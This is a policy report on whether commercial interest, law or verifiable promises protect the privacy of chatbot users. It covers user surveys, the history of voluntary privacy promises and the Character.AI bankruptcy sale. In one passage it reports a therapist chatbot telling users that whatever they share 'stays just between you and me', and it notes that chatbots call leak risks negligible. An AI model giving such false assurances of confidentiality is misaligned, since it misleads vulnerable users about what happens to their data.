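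An invented example makes the three views easier to compare. Suppose a safeguard costs a chatbot company $1 per user per year and makes it give up data worth another $4. Without the safeguard, 2% of users would leave, and each user is worth $100 a year. Adopting it gains the company 0.02 × $100 = $2 per user but costs $5, so the company does not adopt. More generally, adoption pays when

s × L + p × F > c + d.

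Here s is the share of users who would leave without the safeguard, and L is what each user is worth. The chance of a penalty for lacking the safeguard is p, the size of that penalty per user is F, the cost of the safeguard is c, and the value of the lost data is d. The three views differ mainly over how large s and p are and what could raise them.

### The case for commercial interest

The commercial argument is that people confide more in a product they trust. A chatbot that knows more about its users can help them more, so they stay longer and pay more. A company that protects privacy should therefore take customers from one that doesn't. Christakis says trust is becoming a differentiator among chatbots and "increasingly, a competitive moat", and warns that users who are unsure about confidentiality avoid the most valuable uses. EMARKETER's *Google and Apple redefine AI trust as privacy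 becomes the new premium* presents the two companies' private clouds as a premium feature, though it also mentions stricter privacy laws as a reason for Google's.

An older version comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1980 that when competition works, "there is no reason to interfere to protect one party" in a voluntary exchange (quoted in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone, 2026). The law professor Eric Goldman put it more bluntly in 2002: "Consumer behavior will tell companies what level of privacy to provide." *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) collects this and similar statements.

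If trust wins customers, as the first version holds, companies should build strong safeguards, so weak ones would count against that version. Goldman's argument is compatible with either, because it treats users' staying as evidence that they don't mind weak safeguards.

Opponents of mandates also argue that laws can hinder privacy protection. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who argues that companies facing many different state laws spend their money on complying with each one "rather than developing the best privacy and security options". Adam Thierer predicted a "crazy-quilt" of state chatbot rules that would limit competition, according to the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*.

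In the invented example, commercial interest is enough to make the company protect privacy if more than 5% of users would otherwise leave. If only 2% would leave, it is still enough when the data is worth less than $1 to the company, as it might be for a phone maker with no advertising business.

### The case for binding law

Advocates of law point first to the value of the data. Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, writes in *We need to talk about chatbot privacy* that the appeal of personalisation leads developers to "sacrifice privacy at the altar of utility". Advertising strengthens that incentive. If it raised the value of the data in the example from $4 to $10, the company would not adopt the safeguard unless more than 11% of users were ready to leave.

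Their second premise is that users can't see what happens to their chats. The leading chatbots' privacy policies take more than 20 minutes to read (Cawley, 2026, *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*), and they don't reveal everything. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and apps of nine AI services and found that several passed conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies, often with identifiers that could link them to a person. Some also left the web addresses of conversations open, so advertising trackers could read the whole text.

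Markets are known to fail when buyers can't judge quality. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) recounts George Akerlof's 1970 description of a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons", so both sell at the same price. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so the price falls as the share of bad products rises. When it falls below the cost of making a good product, sellers of good products leave and average quality falls again. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies this model to the capability of AI products, not their privacy.

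The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg saw the same problem in online advertising, where consumers cannot recognise privacy "and hence will not pay for it". *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) quotes this and notes that a few search engines advertise their privacy but website publishers rarely do. In the invented example, perhaps 6% of users would leave if they knew the safeguard was missing, but only a third of those users can tell. A rival could then claim to have the safeguard, save the $5 by leaving it out, and look just as good. The model is too pessimistic to fully describe the AI market, since Apple, Google and Meta have all built sealed systems even though most users can't evaluate them.

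The third premise is that defaults determine the outcome, because people don't change settings they don't know about. Onur Alp Soner, who runs an analytics company, argues in SiliconANGLE's *AI, user data and the asymmetry of understanding* (2026) that companies should bear responsibility because they choose the defaults, retention periods and data flows. In 2025 testimony to a US House subcommittee, quoted by Christakis, Jennifer King made the related point that general-purpose chatbots are designed to maximise engagement and are not bound by any professional duty to put users' well-being ahead of the business model.

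Advocates conclude from these premises that the pressure must come from outside the market. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called chatbot regulation "long overdue" in a press release from EPIC, a US privacy group. The federation has drafted a model bill that covers the use of chats for advertising and the sale of chat logs. Even *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), which argues that competition can handle most risks from what chatbots say, treats privacy separately.

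A law that creates a 10% chance of a $40 penalty per user adds $4 to the $2 the company already gains from the safeguard. The total of $6 exceeds the $5 cost, so the company adopts it. This result depends on enforcement. If regulators caught only 5% of offenders, the total would be $4, and the company would save money by breaking the law.

### The case for promises that outsiders can check

Supporters of voluntary promises accept that an ordinary promise is weak, and want promises precise enough that everyone can agree when a company has broken one. "We delete temporary chats within 30 days" meets this test, but "we respect your privacy" does not. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out a similar lack of precision in the commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The companies promised to release their models' weights "only when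 intended" but did not explain how they would decide when to release them.

Outsiders must also be able to check the promise. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, suggest privacy badges that a third party verifies. If verification lets users in the example see which companies have the safeguard, and the share who would leave without it rises from 2% to 6%, the company gains $6 by adopting it, without a regulator having to act. A company that has built the safeguard also has a reason to invite inspection, which sets it apart from rivals that merely claim to have it.

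The last requirement is a credible threat of law. Ee and O'Brien questioned how much force voluntary commitments would have without new legislation. The threat can also come from existing laws. In a guide on chatbots and minors, EPIC and three former federal officials argue that regulators need not wait for chatbot-specific laws. The FTC's case against Facebook rested on a claim of deception, so when a company makes a precise public promise, regulators can also hold it to that promise.

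Weak verification and a weak threat of a penalty can work together even when neither would work alone. If verification raised the share of users who would leave to only 4%, the company would gain $4, which is too little. A 5% chance of the $40 penalty would add $2 to the original $2, and that $4 is also too little. With both, the company would gain $6, which is enough.

One could object that this view reduces to the other two. If companies adopt the safeguard because of verification, commercial interest was enough once users had better information, and if they adopt it because of the threat of a law, law was necessary after all. Which of the two reasons applies matters most when the threat fades. If a bill fails and the chance of a penalty drops to zero, a company that adopted the safeguard only because of the bill has a reason to remove it, while a company that would lose 6% of its users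 does not. But companies can refuse verification, and someone has to pay for it. In the example, a check that cost the company more than $1 per user would eliminate its gain.

### What users say a private chatbot is worth

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, offers the most direct recent estimate of demand for privacy. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user chose between two hypothetical plans six times and could decline both. The plans differed in price, human review, training on conversations and sponsored answers. Zou compared each feature's effect on people's choices with the effect of adding a dollar to the monthly price.

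| What users would pay to avoid, per month | All tasks | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little difference | Little difference |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Avoiding human review would be worth about $134 a year, far more than the $5 in the invented example. If people chose products according to such values, companies would be competing hard to stop their staff from reading users' chats. But the choices were hypothetical, and the survey told people exactly how each plan treated their data, which they seldom know when they choose a real product. Only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

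People's choice of products also suggests weaker demand. The three values in the table add up to $20.63 a month. Lumo, a chatbot that Proton markets as private, costs less than that, with a free tier and a $12.99 monthly plan, according to TechRadar's *Users no longer need to choose between powerful AI capabilities*. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of Zou's respondents and Gemini for 25%. People may prefer those products' quality or may never have heard of the alternatives. Even strong sales of a private chatbot might not show demand for privacy. ZURB's *Privacy just became a feature people will pay for* notes that one such chatbot, Venice, also markets itself as "uncensored", so some customers may choose it for its lack of filters.

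People don't always use the product they trust more, either. Among people who ranked both products, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Gemini, but only 7% used Claude as their main assistant. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Using Claude may lead people to trust it, or only people who already trusted it may have tried it.

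Some evidence supports the premise that people confide more when they feel safe. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which people who ran language models on their own computers reported sharing most kinds of personal data more often than other users. They may have felt more in control, or they may have installed a local model because they had sensitive things to discuss.

However, people also confide in chatbots they don't trust. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. DuckDuckGo, which sells private AI chat, surveyed nearly 2,000 US adults for *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) and found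 that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people they trusted. This is a serious problem for the commercial view, because a company that already receives people's secrets has less to gain by earning their trust.

On average, however, Tran's respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Makers of personal agents need this kind of access, so they may have more to gain from protecting privacy than makers of ordinary chatbots. That assumes people will be as cautious in practice as they were in the survey.

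### The dispute over the privacy paradox

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the "privacy paradox". In a German experiment that Solove reviews, people could buy a DVD from either of two almost identical shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 95% had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. According to Cofone, buyers showed no preference between the shops even when the prices were equal.

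Another study asked Gmail users about software that scanned their email. They rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a version without it. Those willing to pay would pay a median of $15 a year, and 3% of all respondents would pay more than $120. People may well object more to a human reader than to software, but these lower amounts are a reason to treat Zou's $134 average cautiously.

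The law professor James Cooper considers behaviour a better guide than surveys to how much people value privacy. Surveys, in Cooper's words, "tell us only that privacy, like most other things, has value", and what matters is how much privacy people will trade for something else. On this view, people willingly give up data in exchange for free services, and regulators who rely on surveys will demand too much privacy.

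Behaviour is also an unstable guide to demand for privacy. Winegar and Sunstein found that people would pay about $5 a month to keep their data private but wanted $80 a month to give that privacy up. The value people put on privacy depends heavily on who has the right to the data at the start. A company with an opt-out default that sells privacy as an extra will see the low figure and conclude that demand is weak. If it had to buy permission from its users, it would face a price closer to the high figure.

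Solove rejects the privacy paradox. Choosing a cheaper DVD is a decision about one risk in one setting, while saying that privacy matters expresses a general view, so the two don't conflict. Someone who gives data to one company has not agreed to every later use of it. Solove also thinks people can't manage their privacy well even with good information, because too many organisations hold their data and combine it in ways nobody can foresee. He therefore argues that law should regulate how systems handle data instead of giving people more settings.

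Cofone also denies the paradox but attributes people's choices to uncertainty. In an online experiment, 357 people could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they didn't. They could choose at once or wait a week for more information about the website. Someone who fears temptation should want to commit early to the private option, while someone who is unsure of the risk should want to wait.

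| Group | Private voucher now | Public voucher now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for either choice | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, because charging them to decide early changed many more choices than charging them to wait. The experiment supports this only weakly. Only 22% waited when it was free, so that share could rise much more than it could fall. Some of those who waited in the last group may have wanted the extra dollar. The more direct comparison is between the 17 people who paid to wait and the 12 who paid to commit to privacy, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also asked about people's favourite drinks, which are much less sensitive than the medical details someone might confess.

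### Whether knowing more changes what people do

Users do lack information. Roughly 60% of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 25% knew that law enforcement could subpoena AI chats. Most participants in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) knew of no way to protect themselves except leaving information out.

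It is less clear that information would make people act. Zou counted how many of five protections people used, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. Those who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more protections on average, so Zou calls privacy behaviour an information problem. But each step on a five-point scale of concern went with another 0.17 protections, so the most concerned people used about 0.67 more than the least concerned. People may also learn the policy while looking for privacy settings. Solove cites a 2019 study of app users with technical backgrounds who understood the risks well and still wouldn't pay for privacy.

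Erlei and colleagues used real money to test how information about risk affects people's choices. They offered 610 people an AI shopping assistant that increased their earnings but needed their data, which might leak to a pricing algorithm and cost them money later. A comparison group also shared data but risked the same loss through a random surcharge. When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used the assistant, whether the danger was a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, fewer used it if the danger was a leak.

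Vagueness about the risk of a leak therefore put people off more than the leak itself did. On average, participants also bid more than the theoretical value for a label that would reveal whether an AI system kept their data safe. Both results suggest that a company could gain from outside verification. But people treated a leak of known probability as no worse than an ordinary charge of the same size, so clear information might reassure some users instead of driving them away. Nobody has shown that verification would triple the share of users who leave a real chatbot, as it does in the invented example.

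### Where the views predict different things

Evidence about users isn't enough to decide between the three views, because a company responds to what it expects users, journalists and regulators to do. The views also make different predictions about companies.

| Question | Commercial interest is enough | Only binding law is enough | Checkable promises work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies keep voluntary promises? | Usually, because users punish a breach | Only until breaking them pays | Precise, checkable ones more often than vague ones |
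| Do safeguards appear unforced? | Often, even where data earns money | Mainly where they cost little | Mainly where outsiders can verify them |
| What does public exposure add? | A lot, because users learn whom to leave | Little that lasts | Most where it reveals a broken promise and a regulator might act |
| What does law add? | Mainly expense | Safeguards that companies would otherwise reject | Pressure, even before it passes |

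A phone maker that limits its own access to chats fits both the commercial and the legal view, since the data may be worth little to it. A company that gave up income it earns from chats, without pressure from a law, investigation or scandal, would be much stronger evidence for the commercial view.

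## Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. If users punish broken promises, as the commercial view predicts, companies should mostly keep theirs. Testing this requires a promise specific enough to compare with what the company did. Many complaints about chatbots can't be used for this test, because a provider that changes its terms to allow training on chats usually hasn't broken a formal promise.

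### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to" several aims, including "advancing privacy". Most of the text concerned other matters, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights from theft and marking AI-generated images.

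Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared these promises with the companies' public record. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A zero therefore means they found no adequate public evidence. A company could have kept a promise without saying so, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

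OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The average was 52.3% in the full preprint. A shorter version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings gives slightly different averages, 53.3% in its results and 54% in its summary.

The preprint's scores for individual promises vary much more than that. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but many companies got those points automatically because their main models produced neither. Protecting model weights costs money and wins few customers, and the average score for it was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, because companies have reason not to publish details of their security.

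### What counted as advancing privacy

Ten companies earned the point for advancing privacy: Amazon, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Salesforce. Adobe, Anthropic, Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI did not. The table gives the evidence for the companies best known for consumer products.

| Company | Point | Evidence that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Published research, for example on generating text privately |
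| Apple | Yes | Published research and Private Cloud Compute |
| Google | Yes | Research on privacy in AI |
| Meta | Yes | A privacy guide for generative AI and larger privacy teams |
| Microsoft | Yes | Privacy tools for its cloud customers |
| OpenAI | Yes | A page about consumer privacy |
| Anthropic | No | None found |

OpenAI received a point for a web page describing how it tries to limit personal information in training and in its models' answers. The criterion required only efforts to reduce privacy risks connected with generated text or stored user data, regardless of how extensive or effective those efforts were. Because the scoring was yes-or-no, Apple also received one point for designing a new kind of server system.

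Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit when its other conduct conflicted with the promise, because the White House text never defined the promise. They doubt that commitments this vague mean much, and the privacy results support that doubt. Meta got the point and Anthropic didn't, even though Meta trained on conversations with its chatbot. At the end of 2024, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default and had published Clio, its system for studying conversations without reading them.

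The study cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, a month before it signed, so it is very unlikely to have built the system because of the promise. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for the next eight, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fit the first group's business better.

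Measuring the promise's effect would require scores from before it was made and a comparison group that never signed. If signers' scores rose from 40% to 52% over two years while those of similar non-signers rose from 40% to 50%, about two of the twelve points could be attributed to the promise. But nobody collected the earlier scores. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment six months after signing, which would at least make it easier to see what they had changed.

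### Older promises about privacy online

Companies began making privacy promises about 25 years before the White House commitments, and several have had time to succeed or fail. The FTC could act on deceptive promises but had no power to require companies to make them in the first place. The last column shows who else was supposed to enforce each promise.

| Promise | Who made it | Enforcer besides the FTC |
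|---|---|---|
| Tell visitors how a website uses their data, and give them some control | US website owners and trade groups, late 1990s | Usually none |
| Meet the privacy standards behind a TRUSTe seal | Websites that paid for the seal, from 1997 | TRUSTe |
| Let people opt out of targeted advertising | The Network Advertising Initiative, 2000 | The group itself |
| Respect a browser's Do Not Track signal | US advertising trade groups, 2012 | The trade groups |
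| Describe an app's use of data accurately on a label | App developers, from 2020 | Apple and Google |

The FTC checked the first promise by visiting more than 1,400 websites for its report *Privacy Online* (1998). Over 85% of them collected personal information. In the general sample of commercial sites, only 14% gave any notice of what they did with that information, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

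The FTC surveyed websites again for *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace* (2000). By then, 88% of a random sample of busier sites posted at least some statement about privacy. But only 20% of the sites that collected personal information at least partly met all four of the FTC's standards: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security.

Website owners had therefore kept the part of their promise that was publicly visible and easiest to keep, since a notice can disclose almost any practice without limiting it. The improvement also came while the FTC was counting privacy notices and Congress was considering a law, though the web was maturing and some of the improvement might have happened anyway. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for legislation in 2000. A new chairman dropped the request the following year, and Congress never passed the general privacy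 law they wanted.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe was a non-profit that let websites display its seal if they met its privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared sites with and without the seal using ratings from SiteAdvisor, which checked websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

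Edelman's explanation is that dubious websites gain more from a seal than websites people already trust, so they are the most likely to sign up if the certifier accepts nearly everyone. TRUSTe also earned its income from the websites it judged. A rival scheme run by the Better Business Bureau screened applicants more strictly, and its members did no worse than other sites. SiteAdvisor's ratings measured general trustworthiness, not whether a site kept to its privacy policy, so the study is better evidence of which sites bought the seal than of how they handled data.

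The FTC acted against TRUSTe itself. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked its members every year, but between 2006 and 2013 it skipped the check more than 1,000 times. In 2014, after people had been relying on its seal for 17 years, it agreed to pay $200,000.

### An opt-out that worked and a signal that didn't

The Network Advertising Initiative was a group of companies that tracked people across websites to choose advertisements for them. Its members promised an opt-out, which stored a small file, called a cookie, in the user's browser. When the browser next contacted the advertising company, the cookie signaled the company's software not to target that person.

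In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Tools for Limiting Behavioral Advertising* (2012), Balebako, Leon and colleagues tested whether Google's opt-out cookie stopped it from targeting ads based on browsing history. They had browsers visit websites on a chosen subject, then compared the text ads Google showed them with those it showed browsers without that history. The targeting largely disappeared when the opt-out cookie was in place, so Google had kept this promise.

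The company probably kept this promise for several reasons. The promise was precise, and a program carried it out automatically, so no employee had to decide anything. Outsiders could test it with an ordinary browser. It also cost the company little, because people had to find the opt-out page themselves and lost their choice whenever they cleared their cookies. The experiment covered only one company's text advertisements, so it doesn't show that all members kept the promise.

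Other members did worse. Jonathan Mayer, then a researcher at Stanford, examined 64 of them for *Tracking the Trackers* (2011) and found that more than half left their tracking cookies in place after a user opted out. Most of these companies had broken no promise, because the group's rules required members to stop targeting people who opted out, but not to stop collecting their data. At least eight had promised to stop tracking and left the cookies there anyway. At least ten others stopped tracking although they hadn't said they would.

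In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser. Google had told them that Safari's standard settings would block its advertising cookies, and then got around those settings. The FTC also charged that Google had falsely claimed to follow the Network Advertising Initiative's code. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first deception, but it could seek a penalty from Google because the company was already under an order from an earlier privacy case.

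Do Not Track was meant to replace opt-out cookies with a single browser setting. The browser would add a short signal to every request, asking the website and its advertisers not to track the user. At a White House event in February 2012, the main advertising trade groups promised to honour the signal within about nine months.

The promise had two weaknesses. The parties had not agreed what "tracking" meant, and the trade groups had assumed that only people who chose the setting would send the signal. A few months later, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send it by default. The trade groups replied that their members did not have to honor a signal that no user had chosen. In terms of the payoff example, companies that honored the signal would now lose the value of data from everyone using Microsoft's browser, instead of from a few cautious users.

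Balebako and colleagues found early on that Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to track the user, made no difference to Google's text advertisements, though Google had not yet undertaken to honour it when they ran their tests. A standards group worked on a definition until 2019, then closed without an agreed standard for lack of adoption. Few companies ever honoured the signal, and nobody could penalise those that ignored it. Mozilla removed the setting from its Firefox browser in 2025.

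### Privacy labels in the app stores

Apple has required developers to publish a privacy label for each app since December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. But developers fill in the labels without an outside check, so the accuracy of each label still depends largely on the developer.

Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared iPhone apps' privacy labels with the apps' behaviour in *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), a study of 1,759 apps. About 22% of the apps with labels claimed to collect no data. Of these, 80% contained tracking software, and 69% contacted a known tracking company when first opened. Some of these labels may still have been correct, because Apple doesn't count data as collected if the developer uses it to answer a request and then discards it. However, that exception is unlikely to explain most cases.

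*See No Evil* (Mozilla Foundation, 2023) compared the privacy labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps. The comparison can't show which document was wrong, but a user who read only the label would have been misled about the policy. Google's rules also let developers leave some data transfers off the label, such as those to companies that process data on their behalf.

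Apple and Google can make a developer correct a label, or they can remove the app. But they earn commission from many of the apps they would have to remove, and checking millions of labels would be expensive. Labels are precise and researchers can test them, so on the third view they should have done better. They fell short because a developer with a false label ran little risk that anyone would check it, and even less that a store would act.

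### What happens to a promise when the company fails

A bankrupt company has little reason to protect its reputation, and it has a duty to raise money for its creditors. Its customers' data may be one of the few assets it can still sell.

The best-known early case is Toysmart, an online toy shop controlled by Disney, which had promised never to share customers' information. It failed in 2000 and offered its customer list for sale. The FTC sued, and in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The promise was kept because it allowed no exceptions, the FTC was willing to enforce it, and Disney had a family brand that it could protect cheaply.

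In 2005, the US Congress changed bankruptcy law to address sales of personal data that would conflict with the bankrupt company's privacy policy. Before deciding whether to approve such a sale, the court must have an independent privacy ombudsman appointed to advise it. Companies have since tended to write policies that allow the transfer of data to a new owner, which avoids the conflict.

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, has become the largest test of this arrangement for chatbots. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some of these users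 had written to "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The data also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

There is a dispute over what Character.AI had promised its users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), California's attorney general quoted the line "we do not sell" personal information from the company's privacy policy. The company replied that the policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

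The chatbots' own output was much less ambiguous. When consumer groups tested a therapist character, it produced the line "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the line from a filing by the states. A user in distress is far more likely to have read that line than the privacy policy, though nobody at the company wrote it and a lawyer could argue that it binds no one.

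The Trustee and a group of states asked for a privacy ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not order it. By 18 November the states had a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's Department of Justice in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

The first bid for the platform was $10 million, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge refused, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Rijo (2026) noted in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract depended on a court order allowing the transfer of chats without further consent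 from users.

In late November, 42 attorneys general from both parties objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The proposed terms would have allowed the buyer to disregard the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). California's attorney general called the plan illegal under federal and state law. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms or at least keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of any sale.

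Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that user data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, but that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not be transferred. It denied that the deal was a sale to a data buyer.

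The company excluded minors about a week after the attorneys general objected, which gave them part of what they had asked for, so legal pressure is the most likely explanation. Roughly 19 million US accounts remain in the sale. The company's wording does not make clear whether the sale includes chats that a current 18-year-old wrote at 16, or chats written by a child who gave a false age. The states had specifically objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors.

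As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month. The judge could still attach conditions that bind the new owner. In its announcement, the company describes the buyer as committed to maintaining its privacy standards but mentions no contract term requiring this. Without such a term or a court order, the adults whose chats are in the sale would again be relying on a voluntary promise, this time from the buyer.

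## What companies do when no law requires it

A bankrupt company needs a judge's approval to sell its users' chats, but a solvent one can usually change how it uses them by publishing new terms, and few US laws prevent this. If commercial interest is enough to protect privacy, some companies should have adopted safeguards that nobody demanded, and kept them.

### Two comparisons of chatbot policies

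In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, ranging from main privacy policies to help pages linked inside the chatbots, mostly in the versions available in May 2025. Team members labelled the passages on training, storage and similar practices by hand, and a colleague checked each person's work.

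The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training. They relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot, which said Amazon might use conversations to improve its AI models. Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". The main finding is solid for the other five companies, but the finer details are less reliable. For example, the table lists a way to opt out for Google, but the text says Google gave no clear one.

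King and colleagues also assume that if a policy says a company may train on chats, the company does so unless the policy rules it out. This is a fair guess about companies that are short of training data, but a company can reserve a right and never use it.

Many of the rules on training were in help pages and supplementary notices instead of the main privacy policy. OpenAI spread its rules across at least six documents. Most companies email users about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the supplements, so a provider can change an important rule without most users knowing.

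Of the five chatbots that Christakis compared in February 2026, only Gemini warned users in the interface that people might read their chats. ChatGPT was the only one with advertising. All five providers promised in some form not to sell chats, but such promises don't cover vendors that process chats for them. Users usually can't find out which vendors see readable text. Two of the chatbots also exchanged data with their companies' other services.

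Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has a setting that lets users opt out of having their data used for training. But since January 2026, the terms of X, the social network that includes Grok, have let X use prompts and answers "for any purpose", which seems to undercut that setting. DeepSeek's policy mentions a right to opt out of training but doesn't clearly explain how to use it.

Christakis also asked all five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. Every answer began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then acknowledged that training could cause such a leak. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its provider's practices, but it may be the only explanation a worried user reads.

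Both studies examined what companies published and did not test their systems. The table combines their findings with news reports from November 2026 that quote or link to the providers' pages. The last column matters because these terms change often.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default | If the user opts out | How long the provider keeps chats | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on every personal plan | Chat history stays | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | February 2026, temporary chats November 2026 |
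| Gemini | Yes for adults, until new settings began to arrive | Chat history stays, under the new settings | 18 months; about two months for temporary chats or with history off | November 2026 |
| Claude | Yes | Chat history stays | Up to five years in internal systems, or 30 days after opting out; incognito chats 30 days | February 2026, incognito chats November 2026 |
| Grok | Yes | Grok still works | Private and deleted chats 30 days | February 2026 |
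| Meta AI, ordinary chats | Yes | No clear way to opt out | No fixed limit | May 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, except for signed-in users under 18 | Opt-out available | Limited period | May 2025 |
| Amazon Nova | Probably | Not stated | No fixed limit | May 2025 |

The periods in the table have exceptions, mainly for safety, legal demands and chats that reviewers have read.

Some companies went further than their rivals. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, although it didn't verify their ages. But none of the seven chatbots clearly required users to opt in before using their chats for training, though Claude had done so until 2025.

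### The screen that changed Claude's default

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed or had sent feedback. According to Christakis, this had become a significant selling point among people who cared about privacy. In August, Anthropic announced new terms and asked existing users to accept them by 28 September. The acceptance screen included a switch, on by default, for helping to improve Claude. Users who accepted without turning it off allowed Anthropic to train on their new chats and keep them for up to five years.

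Anthropic describes users who leave the switch on as having opted in, while King and colleagues call the same arrangement an opt-out default, although a footnote in their paper describes the change backwards. "Opt-out" is more accurate because Anthropic trains on the chats of anyone who leaves the setting unchanged. In Anthropic's defence, it put the choice in front of every existing user and shows it to new users when they sign up. ChatGPT's equivalent is in a settings menu, labelled "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues criticise that label as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing.

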